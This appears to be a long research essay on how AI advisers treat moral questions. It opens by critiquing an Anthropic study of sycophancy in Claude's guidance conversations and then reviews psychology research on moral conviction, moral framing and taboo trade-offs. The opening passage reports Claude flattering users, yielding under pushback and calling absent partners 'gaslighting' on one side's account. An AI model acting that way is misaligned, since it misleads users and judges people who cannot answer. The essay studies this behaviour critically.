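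Moral problems usually arise in questions about something else, such as a job, a marriage or a bill. A system that allows one label per conversation will tend to file them under those subjects, leaving mainly questions with no other obvious subject under ethics. Some of those would also be missing from this study, because Anthropic excluded requests for general opinions. "Is it wrong to eat meat?" would probably not count as guidance, while "Should I stop eating meat?" would count but might be labeled as health.

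Giving each conversation a single label is a sensible way for a company to learn which subjects people ask about, but it can't show how many of the career and health questions were also moral ones. Allowing several labels per conversation would help if the software could recognize a moral aspect the user hadn't named. Checking whether it can do so again requires a test of moral sensitivity, with the same problems.

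### Agreement in place of judgment

Anthropic's main concern in the study was sycophancy, or agreeing with or praising users too readily. Another Claude model graded the conversations on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships were only 12% of the total but, on these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones.

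Pressure from users seems to be part of the reason. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where users pushed back and in 9% of those where they didn't.

Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship scenarios for training its next models. It then tested the models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, having each new model continue the conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and the rate also fell in other domains. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, since many things change between models. The grading was automatic, and humans checked only a small subset.

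The 25% could be read as the rate at which Claude comforts people when it should be assessing what they did, and some of Anthropic's examples fit that reading. If Claude tells someone that quitting their job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", it hasn't asked about the children or colleagues who might depend on them.

In one common pattern, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. For example, a model might confirm that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user. "Gaslighting" is a psychological term, but using it here also passes moral judgment on the partner, which is a problem because the partner isn't there to answer the accusation.

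A reply can also pass Anthropic's test without making any moral assessment. Suppose a man asks how to hide his savings from his wife before a divorce, and Claude warns him that her lawyer will find the money. Claude has pushed back, and a grader could fairly call the reply honest and unsycophantic. But the reply treats the plan only as risky, so Claude would have no argument left if the man answered that his lawyer was better than hers.

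Models in the Reddit comparison were more reluctant than people to recommend leaving an abusive partner. This is compatible with assistants agreeing about who is to blame, because such agreement commits them to much less than saying what the user should do. An assistant could tell a woman that her husband treats her cruelly and suggest a therapist without addressing whether she ought to leave.

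## Surveys of moral conviction and how it changes over time

Before anyone can test whether an assistant notices what matters morally in a story, somebody has to decide what does. The psychologist Linda Skitka leaves that decision to the people she surveys. She asks how far they see their own view of an issue as a moral one, and calls the answer moral conviction.

### The questions in the scale

*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) gives several versions of the scale. In a common one, people rate how much their feelings about an issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions". They then rate how much those feelings rest on "fundamental questions of right and wrong" and how much on moral principles. They answer each question on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". The 2005 version had only the first question.

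People can hold the same position with very different levels of moral conviction. Suppose a parent and the school cook both want chicken off the canteen menu. The parent thinks poultry farms are cruel and answers "very much" three times. The cook is tired of chicken spoiling in an old fridge and answers "not at all".

The scale assumes that people can tell which of their views are moral, and that views can be moral to different degrees. Participants draw the boundary that Turiel drew himself in the case of incest. Two people who both answer "very much" may therefore mean different things by "moral", and their answers would not show the difference.

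Skitka and her co-authors object to researchers deciding in advance which issues are moral. One study of the 2004 US presidential election treated abortion and gay marriage as moral issues, and the economy and the Iraq war as non-moral ones. It concluded that the economy and the war did more to shape people's choice of candidate. The researchers had not asked voters which issues they saw as moral, so someone who opposed George W. Bush because they thought the invasion was a crime would have counted as voting on non-moral grounds.

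### Conviction and other strong attitudes

Moral conviction may be different from a strong opinion. Researchers measure the strength of an opinion by several things, including importance (how much a person cares), certainty (how sure they are) and extremity (how far their view is from the middle of the scale). The cook might score high on all three about the chicken and still see nothing moral in it.

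The main evidence that conviction differs from the other measures, such as importance, is statistical. Conviction usually still predicts people's behaviour after researchers adjust for those measures, and in Skitka's 2005 data some of them were related to other variables in the opposite direction from conviction. The adjustment is imperfect because one or two survey questions measure importance imprecisely, so some of the effect attributed to conviction may be due to importance.

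Bloom (2013), in *The Public's Compass*, links moral conviction to extreme attitudes, voting on issues and political participation. Skitka and colleagues criticize her measure for mixing conviction with things that conviction should predict, such as the belief that a view holds for everyone. A scale that counts that belief as part of conviction can't be used to show that people with strong convictions tend to hold it.

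### What conviction predicts

People treat their moral convictions much like facts. Across 21 issues in three studies, moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with how objectively true people thought their position was, and at 0.44 with how universally they thought it applied. These correlations are large for survey research, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

A meta-analysis of 21 data sets, covering 40 issues and 39,085 cases, found that people with stronger moral convictions were also more likely to vote or campaign. This was equally true on the left and the right.

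People with strong moral convictions about an issue also defer less to authority. In 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld states' power to decide whether to legalize physician-assisted suicide. How fair people thought the ruling was, and whether they accepted it, depended more on their moral conviction about assisted suicide than on how legitimate they had thought the Court beforehand. In Mullen and Nadler (2008), participants who had read about a legal decision that went against their moral convictions were more likely to steal a pen they had been lent. Group opinion also has less effect on people with strong moral convictions, even when they have to disagree in public.

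Fair procedures don't seem to help much either. Skitka and Houston (2001) told participants about a criminal defendant who was either executed after a fair trial or killed by a vigilante before the trial began. When participants believed he was guilty or believed he was innocent, the way he died didn't affect how fair they thought his death was. It mattered only when his guilt was unclear.

People with strong convictions also keep more distance from those who disagree, sometimes physically, by choosing a chair further away. Garrett and Bankert (2018), in *The Moral Roots of Partisan Division*, used two national samples to argue that moral conviction adds to hostility between American parties beyond the effect of party loyalty. A study by Bizumic and colleagues found no link between conviction and prejudice, but it didn't record whether participants agreed with the people they were judging.

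The result that matters most for a council comes from *No Compromise* (Ryan 2017), which found in three studies that people with moralized attitudes opposed compromises, punished politicians who made them and gave up material gains. Suppose the council proposes one meat-free day a week. Parents who care about the cost might well accept it, but a parent who thinks the farms are cruel may object that the other four days are still cruel, and one who thinks feeding children meat is a moral duty may see the meat-free day as neglect. This gives some support to Mouffe's worry that moral language makes political conflicts harder to settle. It also supports the abolitionists' side of the argument, since the same convictions get people to take part.

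Most of these findings are correlations, however. People who enjoy arguing may be quicker to call their opinions moral. If so, an adviser who raised the moral question with a calmer parent wouldn't make that parent as stubborn.

### The same issue, different convictions

Thirty-one percent of Americans say abortion isn't a moral issue, even though it is the standard example of one. Wright and colleagues (2008) asked people to sort 40 issues into moral and non-moral, and found none that everyone called moral.

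People on the same political side also differ in moral conviction. In September 2012, supporters of Barack Obama rated their moral conviction about his opponent, Mitt Romney, at an average of 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 5. The standard deviation was 1.48, where the maximum possible, with half answering 1 and half answering 5, is about 2. Saying that Obama supporters saw Romney as a moral issue would therefore have described many of them poorly.

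An adviser can't reliably infer someone's moral conviction from their politics or from the subject, either. *Values in Context* reports five studies with 3,327 participants on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness and loyalty. The theory may predict which side people take on an issue better than it predicts whether they hold that position as a moral conviction. An assistant that knows a parent is left-wing and worried about animals might correctly guess that she dislikes the canteen's chicken but still not know whether she thinks it is morally wrong.

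### Do moralized opinions last longer?

Andrew Luttrell and LaCount Togans (2021) ran five studies in which Americans gave their opinions on 19 topics, from coffee to Donald Trump, and gave them again between a few days and two months later. In the first survey, participants also said how far each opinion had a moral basis. The analysis fitted this equation:

A₂ = a + bA₁ + dM + c(A₁ × M)

A₁ and A₂ are a person's earlier and later opinions, and M is the moral basis they reported at the start. The slope linking the later opinion to the earlier one is b + cM, so moralized opinions are more stable if c is above zero. The table gives the slope for opinions one standard deviation below and above the average in moral basis, with 95% confidence intervals.

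| Topics | People who answered twice | Average gap | Slope, less moral | Slope, more moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 454 | 58 days | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.76) | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.90) |
| Obama, football, fast food, coffee, Muslims | 148 | 23 days | 0.72 (0.66 to 0.78) | 0.80 (0.75 to 0.86) |
| Gambling, organic food, immigration reform, gun control, police | 136 | 5 days | 0.65 (0.56 to 0.74) | 0.74 (0.69 to 0.80) |
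| Genetically modified food, recycling, vegetarianism, Trump, Walmart | 85 | 18 days | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | 0.85 (0.79 to 0.91) |
| Affirmative action, marijuana, same-sex marriage | 572 | 30 days | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.83) | 0.88 (0.85 to 0.91) |
| All 19 | 1,395 | | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.75) | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) |

With every answer converted to a scale from 0 to 1, c was 0.18 across the studies (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23). For example, for two parents who start four points apart on a ten-point scale about school meat, the pooled slopes give an expected gap at the second survey of 3.4 points if both see the matter as strongly moral, and 2.9 points if neither does.

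That is a small difference, and the interaction explained only about 2% of the variation in later opinions. Most opinions barely changed. The effect was clear for Trump and same-sex marriage, not significant for the police, and reversed for coffee. It remained significant in four of the five studies after adjustment for certainty, importance and similar measures, but not in the one on alcohol.

It was no stronger for topics that people on average considered more moral. It depended on whether the individual saw the topic as moral, which is Skitka's main point.

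But these studies measured how long opinions last, whereas an adviser categorizes questions as moral or non-moral. Participants reported the moral basis of each opinion only at the start, so the studies couldn't show whether it changed. A parent could still oppose the canteen's chicken two months later but no longer think of it as a moral matter.

### Conviction during an election campaign

Researchers have to measure moral conviction more than once to see it change. Brandt, Wisneski and Skitka (2015) did this in *Moralization and the 2012 U.S. Presidential Election Campaign*, with 1,513 eligible voters recruited online in September 2012. Participants rated their moral conviction about Obama and Romney, their emotions towards each man, and how harmful or beneficial they thought his victory would be. Fewer than half answered again shortly before election day.

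On average, conviction about people's own candidate hardly changed, rising by an estimated 0.02 points on the five-point scale (95% interval roughly −0.04 to 0.08). Conviction about the opposing candidate rose by 0.24 points (roughly 0.14 to 0.34). These averages leave out most of the change, because individuals moved in both directions. For the opposing candidate, individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points after adjustment for age, education, politics and similar differences. Some of that variation is noise, since people don't always give the same answer twice.

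The more enthusiastic people were about their own candidate in September, the more their moral conviction about him grew. Similarly, greater hostility toward the opposing candidate predicted a larger increase in moral conviction about that candidate. These effects were modest. People one standard deviation more enthusiastic than average showed a change in conviction that was larger by about 0.22 standard deviations among liberals, 0.26 among moderates and 0.11 among conservatives, though the differences between these groups weren't significant. Fear didn't predict changes in conviction, and neither did beliefs about harm or benefit in the sample as a whole.

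Moral conviction also seemed to influence later feelings and expectations. People with stronger convictions in September became more enthusiastic about their own candidate and more hostile to the other. Those with strong convictions about their own candidate came to expect more benefit from his victory and, to the researchers' surprise, less harm from his opponent's. Skitka and colleagues later described this last result as an increase in perceived harm, but the original paper reports a decrease.

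The finding about harm is weaker than it looks. In September, supporters of each candidate already rated the harm of the other's victory at more than 6.3 out of 7. Because nearly everyone expected great harm, the small differences between their ratings couldn't predict much.

### Eating meat

Harm had a larger role in the studies of meat by Feinberg and colleagues. According to Skitka and colleagues' summary, the first study surveyed students at the beginning, middle and end of the semester-long course. The other two studies recruited from the wider community and had seven sessions each. Participants watched videos of animals suffering in meat production in three of the sessions and answered questions in the other four.

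Seeing meat as more of a moral issue was associated with stronger disgust and guilt about eating it, more recognition of harm, and moral piggybacking, which means linking the issue to a principle the person already held.

The material backfired for some participants, who moralized meat less afterwards. They may have looked for counter-arguments because they enjoyed meat. For example, a school cook who has made roast dinners for thirty years might respond to a remark about chickens by insisting that farm animals exist to be eaten.

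### Harm, intuition and emotion

Psychologists disagree about what makes people see an issue as moral. Jonathan Haidt's theory of moral judgment suggests that a quick intuition does, and that people needn't know where it came from. Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argue that the intuition is specifically a perception of harm. Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt (2018) dispute both accounts in *Attitude Moralization*, using the election study and two laboratory experiments.

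In the experiments, participants thought they were doing a recognition task. Each was shown pictures of aborted fetuses, abused animals, overflowing toilets or furniture, for either 14 milliseconds, too briefly to see consciously, or 250 milliseconds. Afterwards, in what they took to be a separate study, they reported their moral conviction about abortion. It rose only among those who had consciously seen the fetuses. The importance they attached to the issue didn't change, which is further evidence that importance and conviction differ. In the second experiment, reported disgust accounted statistically for the increase, but perceived harm and anger did not.

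This is a serious problem for the claim that any passing disgust can moralize an issue, but less of a problem for the claim that intuition in general can. The experiments show that people had to be aware of what they saw, not that they reasoned about it, since a quarter of a second is long enough to see a picture but hardly long enough to deliberate about it. The evidence against the harm explanation is also limited, as Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt acknowledge, because they tested people's considered estimates of harm, whereas Gray and Schein mean harm that people sense at once.

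By 2021, Skitka and colleagues had proposed that two stages, recognition and amplification, could reconcile the findings. Nearly everyone in America knows that abortion is a moral issue for somebody, so a vivid picture only has to amplify that recognition. Most people treat meat as a preference, and for them recognition has to come first, which probably takes information about harm and some thought. If so, a shocking photograph of a chicken shed would have little effect on a cook who has never considered the matter, and a patient explanation might have more.

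This explanation is plausible, but Skitka's group devised it after seeing the results. The group also infers that Americans see eating meat as a preference, largely from how few are vegetarian. But many people eat meat and feel guilty about it, and the group's own rule is to ask people whether they see an issue as moral. A fairer test would show the same material about one issue to people who start with different levels of moral conviction about it.

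### What a panel survey could say about an adviser

None of these studies included an adviser, but a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, easily could. Researchers might ask parents every few months how strongly they see school meat as a moral question and what their assistant has told them about it. If conviction rose after assistants mentioned the chickens, the survey would at least show which came first, which Rozin's single questionnaire on vegetarians couldn't do.

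A panel survey wouldn't establish that an assistant's answers change parents' moral conviction, because parents choose what to ask. A parent who has just seen a documentary about poultry farms may ask an assistant about the subject in moral terms, get a moral answer, and become more convinced over the following month because of the documentary. Brandt's team adjusted for age, gender, education, ideology and political knowledge and still couldn't rule out every such explanation. Their later surveys, after the election, found hardly any effect of emotions or beliefs on conviction, so a panel's results could also depend on its timing.

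Omissions would be harder to detect. If an answer about price keeps the cook from ever thinking about chickens, his conviction stays at 1 in every survey. The same is true of a cook who would never have thought about them anyway. Researchers would need a randomized comparison to separate these cases.

A panel study could still provide evidence against a very large effect. If conviction about meat rose just as fast among people whose assistant never mentions animals as among everyone else, the assistant would probably not be keeping the subject out of moral debate, unless its users had already been moralizing faster. Researchers would also need to track whether convictions fade, since an adviser that always answers in terms of cost might weaken a conviction someone already has. Skitka's group says how convictions fade needs much more study.

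## Experiments with moral and practical arguments

In an experiment, unlike a panel survey, researchers can randomly assign people to read a moral or a practical argument. Psychologists have done this with arguments about hiring software, recycling and marijuana, usually asking for people's views within minutes of reading them.

### The same conclusion for different reasons

*Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports three online experiments with American adults. The first, with 2,151 participants, was about crime-surveillance technology. The other two, with 1,590 and 1,015 participants, were about hiring algorithms, software that helps companies choose employees.

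All participants read a neutral description of the technology, and the control group read nothing else. The other groups also read about a disadvantage and a factual example of it. In the moral versions the disadvantage was harm, unfairness or a loss of liberty, and in the practical versions it was cost and inefficiency. Both kinds of message opposed the technology, so the researchers varied the type of argument without changing its conclusion.

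Participants then rated their support for the technology and their moral conviction about it on seven-point scales. In the first two experiments, they had also given these ratings a week earlier, before seeing any argument, and the researchers adjusted for those answers. The table shows the effect of each message relative to the neutral text.

| Outcome | Message | First experiment (surveillance) | Second (hiring) | Third (hiring) |
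|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the technology | Moral | −0.44 (harm), −0.42 (liberty) | −0.44 | −0.78 |
| Support for the technology | Practical | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.67 |
| Moral conviction | Moral | 0.24 (harm), 0.16 (liberty) | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Moral conviction | Practical | −0.10 (marginal) | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| Compromise in a bargaining game | Moral | | | −0.16 |
| Compromise in a bargaining game | Practical | | | −0.06 (not significant) |

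These figures are values of Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations:

d = (average after the message − average after the neutral text) / standard deviation

If moral conviction had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a d of 0.20 would be a difference of 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. An effect can also be expressed as the chance that a random reader of a moral message has stronger conviction than a random reader of the neutral text. If the ratings follow bell curves, that chance is 50% when d is zero, about 55% when d is 0.16, and about 65% when d is 0.55. For a random reader of the practical message in the third experiment, the chance is about 44%.

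So moral and practical arguments persuaded people about equally but moved their moral conviction in opposite directions. If a council sent half the parents a leaflet about how chickens live and the rest a leaflet about what chicken costs, both groups might vote the same way on the menu for different reasons.

Compared with the neutral text, the arguments mostly had small effects on conviction. But an adviser who argues for something often has to choose between a moral argument and a practical one, so the difference between their effects matters more. That difference was about 0.3 standard deviations in the first experiment, 0.4 in the second and 0.75 in the third.

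The third experiment had much larger effects than the second, which is odd because both used the same messages. Participants in the second had rated their conviction a week earlier and may have wanted to stay consistent. If so, an adviser's choice of argument would have the most effect on people who have never stated a view, such as a cook who has never thought about chickens. This is only a guess, since the two experiments also used different people.

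Participants in Kodapanakkal's experiments rated their moral conviction at about 4.7 to 5 out of 7 before they saw any argument. The experiments therefore mainly show arguments strengthening views that people already saw as moral. The practical messages lowered moral conviction by a fifth of a standard deviation. This is only weak amoralization, because a drop that small from that level doesn't turn a value into a preference.

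Some of the rise in moral conviction may come from participants repeating the message's wording. The moral text about hiring algorithms used the word "immoral" shortly before participants rated how moral their position was. But repetition can't easily explain why, in the third experiment, the moral message also made people more certain of their position and made it more important to them. The practical message made people more certain and more extreme while lowering their moral conviction. A cook who reads about the cost of chicken could therefore become surer that it should be dropped and less inclined to see the matter as a moral one.

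### Anger, disgust and money

Readers of the moral messages about hiring reported more anger and disgust than the control group, and readers of the practical message thought more about financial cost. Disgust was correlated with stronger moral conviction in both hiring experiments, and anger in one of them, while thinking about cost was correlated with weaker conviction. Kodapanakkal and colleagues suggest that these reactions may explain the effects. But these are correlations, and readers of the practical message would be expected to think about costs because the message was about costs.

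The political scientist Scott Clifford tested emotion more directly in 2019. According to Kodapanakkal's team, his experiments found that emotional frames moralized attitudes more than a control frame did. That left open whether unemotional messages lower conviction. The practical messages in the 2022 experiments were both unemotional and about money, so those experiments can't show whether the tone or the subject lowered conviction. An assistant that described chickens' living conditions in a flat, factual tone might have a different effect from one that gave the price per kilo in the same tone.

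### Willingness to compromise

In the third experiment, participants also rated two candidates for mayor who shared their view of the algorithm. One would vote against any proposal that departed from that view, and the other would make concessions in return for gains elsewhere. Participants did the same for two managers.

They then played a bargaining game with real payoffs against someone who held the opposite view. Each player chose one of six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none, and they reached a deal only if both chose the same policy. The researchers measured compromise by the share of the payoff that the policy a player chose would give the opponent.

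People who read the moral message compromised slightly less than the control group. They were 0.16 to 0.22 standard deviations more willing than either of the other groups to support the uncompromising candidate, but their support for the compromising candidate wasn't significantly lower.

The evidence that moral arguments raise conviction is considerably stronger than the evidence that they reduce compromise. Of the ten reported comparisons on compromise, five were statistically significant, three of them only just. The game also doesn't clearly show that moral arguments reduce compromise more than practical ones do. The practical message moved people slightly away from compromise too, and an experiment with 1,015 participants can't reliably distinguish its effect (−0.06) from that of the moral message (−0.16).

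The researchers had also expected the practical message to make people more willing to compromise than the neutral text did, but it didn't significantly do so on any measure. A council that asks its assistant to keep the school menu debate to costs may weaken some parents' moral convictions a little, but these results give it no reason to expect an easier agreement.

### Telling people that their opinion is moral

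Kodapanakkal's messages gave people new reasons as well as a new category. *Making It Moral* (Luttrell et al., 2016) describes three experiments that changed only the label people attached to their own opinion.

In the first experiment, students read about a proposed exam that they would have to pass to graduate, and wrote down their thoughts. Some then had to consider how those thoughts related to their core moral beliefs, while a comparison group considered how they related to equality. The researchers told other students that a computer program had analysed their writing and found that it reflected moral concerns, and told a comparison group that it reflected tradition. The researchers had decided these findings in advance.

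The label didn't change how much the students supported the exam. But among those who now saw their view as moral, that view better predicted whether they would sign a petition for the exam or vote for it. Luttrell reports 138 students, while Ohio State University's *To strengthen an opinion, simply say it is based on morality* (2016) reports 183, so one figure probably has two digits swapped.

The second experiment tested whether a moral label also makes an opinion harder to change. Seventy-three students who favoured recycling wrote down their thoughts about it and were told that, according to the supposed analysis, these were either moral or practical. They then read an essay against recycling. Those given the moral label changed their minds less. This might have been because the essay's objections were mostly practical, which would have suited the group given the practical label. The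 researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 100 people online, using an essay with both moral and practical objections, and got the same result.

Sonia Chopra, a trial consultant who responded to Luttrell's article, objected that equality and tradition can be moral values too. That is a fair criticism of the first experiment but not of the two on recycling, where the alternative label was practicality. The recycling experiments had small samples and, as Luttrell describes them, no group without a label, so the moral label may have strengthened opinions or the practical label may have weakened them.

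Still, these experiments are unusually close to what an assistant could do. If a parent writes a few lines about the chicken served at school, an assistant might reply that this sounds like a moral concern. The parent would learn nothing about chickens but might then hold the same opinion more firmly. The same would apply to a parent who thinks children need meat, because the label in these experiments strengthened people's existing views instead of moving people toward one side.

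### Arguments that fit the listener

People with moral opinions resist some arguments more than others. Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty (2019), in *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, found that moral arguments worked better on people whose opinion had a moral basis, and practical arguments worked better on people whose opinion had less of a moral basis. Psychologists call this persuasive matching.

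Luttrell describes one of the experiments in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Hundreds of people who favoured legalizing marijuana read one of two essays against it. One argued that legalization was harmful and immoral because it would unfairly hurt marginalized groups and create exploitative industries. The other argued that it was unwise and impractical because it would be expensive and difficult to regulate. The more people saw the issue as moral, the less the practical essay persuaded them, but they didn't resist the moral essay in the same way. An experiment on recycling showed the same pattern.

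Kodapanakkal's team originally expected people who cared most about harm to respond to the harm message, and people who cared most about liberty to respond to the liberty message, but found no such effect. Other researchers have had more success with arguments that appeal to a group's favoured values. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, for example, changed American conservatives' opinions on same-sex marriage by describing same-sex couples as proud and patriotic.

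If matching works, an adviser that aims only to persuade will usually use the category the listener already uses. It would give a moral argument to the parent who thinks poultry farms are cruel and a practical one to the cook whose chicken keeps spoiling in the fridge. Judging by Kodapanakkal's results, the parent's moral conviction would then tend to rise and the cook's to fall. They might both end up wanting chicken off the menu but understand each other's reasons less well than before. This is an inference from separate experiments, and confirming it would require testing the whole sequence.

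### A different question about the same act

An adviser can also change whether someone treats a choice as moral without giving any argument, by asking a different question. Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues (2012), in *The Importance of Moral Construal*, showed students 104 actions, such as recycling, studying and shoplifting. Each student rated how morally wrong or right it would be to do a random half of the actions, and how good or bad doing the other half would be for them personally. After each rating, the student said how many other people should do the same.

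In the first experiment, 44 students' average ratings were almost identical for the two questions (4.07 and 4.04 out of 7). But the students answered the moral question faster, in about 3.6 seconds rather than 3.9. Their moral ratings also better predicted what they thought other people should do, with a coefficient of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the other question.

The moral ratings were also slightly more extreme, though this difference was only marginally significant. The researchers measured extremity by squaring each rating's distance from the overall average, which gave 5.85 for moral ratings and 5.59 for personal ones. The square roots of these figures, about 2.42 and 2.36 points, show how small the gap was.

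The two scales also had different labels ("very wrong" to "very right" and "very bad" to "very good"), which the researchers corrected in later experiments. They report that across all three experiments moral evaluations were faster, more extreme and more closely tied to universal rules.

A harder problem in applying this to advice is that the practical question was about the student's own interests. Someone who has just thought about what is good for themselves may need a moment to start thinking about other people, whatever they believe about morality. The cook who asks what chicken costs the school is already thinking about other people, so the cook's question may differ less from a moral one.

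### Short justifications

Short moral justifications may not affect conviction. In *Leaders' Use of Moral Justifications Increases Policy Support* (2015), Alex Van Zant and Don Moore compared leaders who justified a policy by moral values with leaders who cited practical costs and benefits. According to Kodapanakkal and colleagues, the study found no difference in moralization between moral, practical and ambiguous justifications.

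The moral justifications still won more support, because people thought better of the leader's character. The Association for Psychological Science's *CEOs Perceived as Moral Rally More Support* describes an experiment in which a chief executive promised to raise salaries and then broke the promise. The executive's reputation suffered less if the original justification had been moral. People can evidently reward a speaker for moral language without coming to see the policy as more of a moral matter.

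Kodapanakkal's team suspects that the justifications were too brief to change anyone's moral conviction. That is plausible, and a null result can't rule out a small effect. But an assistant's remark about chickens in a menu plan would also be brief, so it would be unwise to expect one sentence to have an effect of 0.55.

### Sleeping pills and traffic deaths

All the messages in the 2022 experiments were about technologies that people already saw as fairly moral matters. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment on taking sleep aids, which hardly anyone moralizes. In it, 282 American adults read about Jordan, who either starts or stops taking a sleep aid, and rated how far they saw sleep aids as a moral issue. They then read that choices like Jordan's cause, or prevent, 2,000 traffic deaths a year, and rated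 sleep aids again.

The average rose from 1.49 to 1.70 on a five-point scale where 1 means "not at all". It rose in all four versions, in which Jordan either started or stopped the pills and this either caused or prevented deaths, and the versions did not differ significantly. Pratt and colleagues conclude that information about harm to others, or about preventing it, is enough to moralize a neutral behaviour.

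That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it, because everyone read about traffic deaths and everyone answered twice. People may take any subject a little more seriously when they spend longer on it, or they may assume their answer ought to change when they see the same question again after reading a dramatic statistic. The largest rise, 0.37 points, was among people who read that taking the pills causes deaths, as the harm explanation would predict, but this is weak evidence because the four versions didn't differ significantly. A fifth group that read about the price of the pills between the two sets of questions would show how much attention and repetition contribute.

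In another experiment in the paper, Pratt and colleagues asked 196 people about Jordan going to a crowded festival while ill. Each person answered only once, so repeated questions can't explain the results. Some read that the illness was extremely contagious and others that it wasn't contagious at all. Some also read that Jordan had oozing boils. Contagion greatly increased moralization, by about 1.4 standard deviations on the reported figures, while the boils made no significant difference. This is a reason to doubt that disgust by itself drove the effects in Kodapanakkal's experiments.

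However, the contagious and non-contagious versions describe different acts, since only the contagious one endangers the crowd. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of supplying a fact about harm than about the effect of describing the same facts in moral terms. If an adviser adds a sentence about how the canteen's chickens live, it might affect a reader more than the word "moral" would, at least if the reader thinks chickens can be victims.

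### How long the effects last

A change in moral conviction matters more if it lasts. In Kodapanakkal's first two experiments, participants read the messages in the second of two sessions, a week after the first, and gave their final answers straight afterwards. The third experiment had only one session. Luttrell's experiments on labels and matching also measured the effects soon after the manipulation, as did the sleep-aid experiment. Pratt and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't follow moralization over an extended period. None of these experiments can therefore show how much of an effect remained after even a day.

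The students in Van Bavel's study switched between moral and personal questions every 13 actions, and their answers changed with the question. This shows that people can quickly change how they evaluate something, though a moral conviction is probably more stable than a rating made in four seconds. Luttrell and Togans found that opinions with a moral basis lasted somewhat better over weeks, but people already held those opinions. An opinion someone has defended to friends for years has more to support it than one formed from a short text in an online survey.

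Feinberg and colleagues' studies of meat-eating lasted much longer, but participants kept receiving new material. The studies are therefore better evidence about repeated exposure than about how long the effect of a single message lasts.

The immediate effects, at least, seem repeatable. Kodapanakkal's team predicted the results of its second and third experiments, and the same hiring messages moved conviction in the expected directions in two samples. In Luttrell's experiments on recycling, the moral label made opinions harder to change among both students and older adults. But in each case the same team ran the repeat and again measured the effects immediately.

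A single answer about school meals would matter little if parents who had each read a moral, practical or neutral one no longer differed in moral conviction a month later. Even then, staff at a school that gets its menus from the same assistant every week would read the same kind of reason about forty times a year. Kodapanakkal and colleagues think repeated messages might have larger effects, but they didn't test this.

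## Experiments on sacred values and taboo trade-offs

Kodapanakkal's moral messages about hiring software made people only slightly less willing to compromise, but few people would call their view of hiring software sacred. A sacred value is one that a person refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods. Psychologists have tested how people react when someone proposes such a trade, and whether they refuse as firmly as they say they do.

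### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, distinguish three kinds of trade-off. A routine trade-off exchanges one ordinary good for another, as when someone pays a cleaner. A taboo trade-off exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary good, as when someone sells their vote. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, as when a hospital must decide which of two dying children will receive the only available liver.

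Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, explain why people will sell something in one setting but not in another. They describe four kinds of relationship. In communal sharing, people give what they can and take what they need. In authority ranking, they defer to rank. In equality matching, they take turns and return favours. In market pricing, they compare things by price or some other ratio. People object when someone applies the rules of one relationship to something that belongs in another, and usually object most when someone puts a price on what they share communally. Customers pay for dinner at a restaurant, but a mother will be hurt if her son asks for the bill after Thanksgiving dinner. In parts of rural Burkina Faso, neighbours will help build a house for nothing and would be insulted by an offer of wages, although the same people work for wages elsewhere.

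Some comparisons also damage the thing compared. If a father works out how much money he would accept for his daughter, most people will think worse of him as a father even if he then turns the money down. Fiske and Tetlock, borrowing from the philosopher Joseph Raz, call this constitutive incommensurability.

Buying chicken for the canteen could accurately be described as any of the three kinds of trade-off. A caterer who compares it with lentils by price is making a routine trade-off. A parent who thinks poultry farms are cruel may see the same purchase as a taboo one, in which the school accepts suffering to save a few pence per portion. If the savings pay for poorer pupils' meals, the council may see it as a tragic one.

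### The administrator who hesitated

In their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and classified 90 of them as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or socialists. The students judged five routine purchases and nine taboo ones, such as buying votes, body organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones. The 12 libertarians felt little outrage at either kind, while the socialists disliked even some routine purchases. An adviser therefore can't assume that everyone in a country considers the same trades taboo.

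The second experiment tested whether people object to someone merely considering a taboo trade. Each of 228 participants read one of eight stories about Robert, who runs health care at a large hospital. In the taboo version, Robert can pay $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that will save Johnny, aged five, or spend the money on better equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic version, he has one liver and must choose between Johnny and a six-year-old boy. The stories also varied which option Robert chose, and whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and took a long time. The table gives the average outrage at Robert, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

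| Robert's choice | Easy and quick | Difficult and slow |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

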